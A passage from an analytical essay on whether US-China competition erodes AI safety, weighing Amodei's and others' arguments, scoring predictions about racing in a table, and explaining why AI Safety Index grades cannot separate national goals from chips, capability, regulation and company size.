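| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Better security and alignment | American companies and Chinese models, to show how much six weeks matters |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It also says that AI's benefits are too great to give up and that developers can build it safely, so fear of China is only one reason. Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom.

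In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. That fits the prediction that a longer lead makes the leader more careful. Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

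Some AI companies have also considered their competitors when weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

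Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a wider pause in which companies in several countries, including China, would stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, but no company offered to stop first.

American companies cite rivals, including China, as a reason not to slow down. It's harder to say that China isn't racing. Moonshot compares its models with the best American ones and nearly matches them on some tests, so at least one Chinese company is competing near the frontier. The Chinese government's goal is less clear, and a company's benchmark scores aren't enough to establish it.

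### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Score | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Different stakes make both sides more careful | Untested | Measure safety effort in both countries before and after one government changes its goal |
| A rival's diffusion goal changes nothing | Untested | Check whether American labs change their safety effort when China's goal changes |
| Careful developers match the most reckless one | Supported by some stated policies, contradicted by the grades | Run the same safety tests on every leading developer's unreleased models |
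| A longer lead makes the leader more careful | Weakly supported, by statements only | Track how long the leader spends on safety tests as its lead grows and shrinks |
| Product safety exceeds protection against catastrophe, especially in China | Supported | Compare Chinese products sold at home with those sold where Chinese rules don't apply |
| The leader cites a rival that isn't racing | First half supported, second half contradicted for Moonshot and untested for the Chinese government | Find out how Chinese labs divide computing power between training and serving users |

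The prediction that developers match the most reckless one gets a mixed score because it fits their policies better than their practice. Moonshot's standard and the weakened American pledges both tie a developer's caution to its rivals' behavior. But Polborn's simplest model predicts that all developers end up equally careful, and the grades range from C+ to F. His version in which recklessness costs money allows for some differences. The grades also measure many things besides how tightly a company restrains its models.

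The evidence supports the product-safety prediction but doesn't show that a diffusion goal caused the pattern. A country with strict content rules and weaker models could get the same grades even if its government badly wanted to reach AGI first.

### Why two countries can't isolate the effect of goals

The average overall score in the index is 1.8 for the American developers and 0.7 for the Chinese ones. That gives a single gap of about one point, and goals are only one of the differences between the countries that could explain it:

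- **Chips:** A developer with too few chips may build weaker models and do less safety research, whatever it wants. American officials accuse Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips, so outsiders can't be sure how severe the shortage is.
- **Capability:** Models with weaker hacking abilities need fewer safeguards against hacking. On one hacking test, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking 50.5 percent, compared with 65.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5. American developers may do more risk assessment partly because their models give them more to assess.
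- **Regulation:** China's rules emphasize content, while the American government has intervened over hacking abilities. Developers may simply do what their own government checks.
- **Company size:** A large company can afford more safety staff than a startup. Size doesn't guarantee safety work, though, since the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.
- **Disclosure:** Companies that publish more give reviewers more to credit, even if they do the same work in private.

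Goals could explain all of the gap between the two countries' averages or none of it, and the averages would be the same either way. Adding more companies from the same two countries would make the averages more reliable but wouldn't separate the effect of goals from the effects of other national differences.

#### Comparing companies in one country

The five American developers' scores range from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic, a spread twice as large as the gap between the national averages. National goals can't explain that spread, because the five companies face the same government and much the same rules.

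The Chinese scores don't follow the companies' stated interest in AGI either. The leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about AGI, but DeepSeek scores 0.47 and Alibaba scores 0.87, almost the same as Z.ai's 0.88. Three companies are too few to support a conclusion, and Moonshot isn't in the index.

Even if more companies are compared, their goals and safety efforts may have a common cause. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices. Its employees may therefore influence both its goals and how carefully it works, so comparing Anthropic with another lab wouldn't show that one causes the other.

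#### Comparing the same companies over time

Comparing a developer with its own past removes some of these differences, because its size and home country change slowly. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition, Meta's overall grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. The average letter grade fell by 0.4 points for the three Chinese developers and 0.2 points for the five American ones.

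The extra fall of 0.2 points in China could measure the effect of a change in goals only if China's goals changed in those months and no other change was unique to China. Nothing suggests that this was the case. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which may have changed some grades.

A change in one government's goal while chips and rules stayed the same would be much more informative. Suppose China's leaders announced that they wanted to reach AGI first. If only the winner's safety counts and a Chinese lab is the rival that limits the leader's safety, the leading American lab should become less careful, even though its own goal hasn't changed. If the most reckless competitor sets the risk, American labs' safety effort should stay the same unless China now wants to win even more than the United States does.
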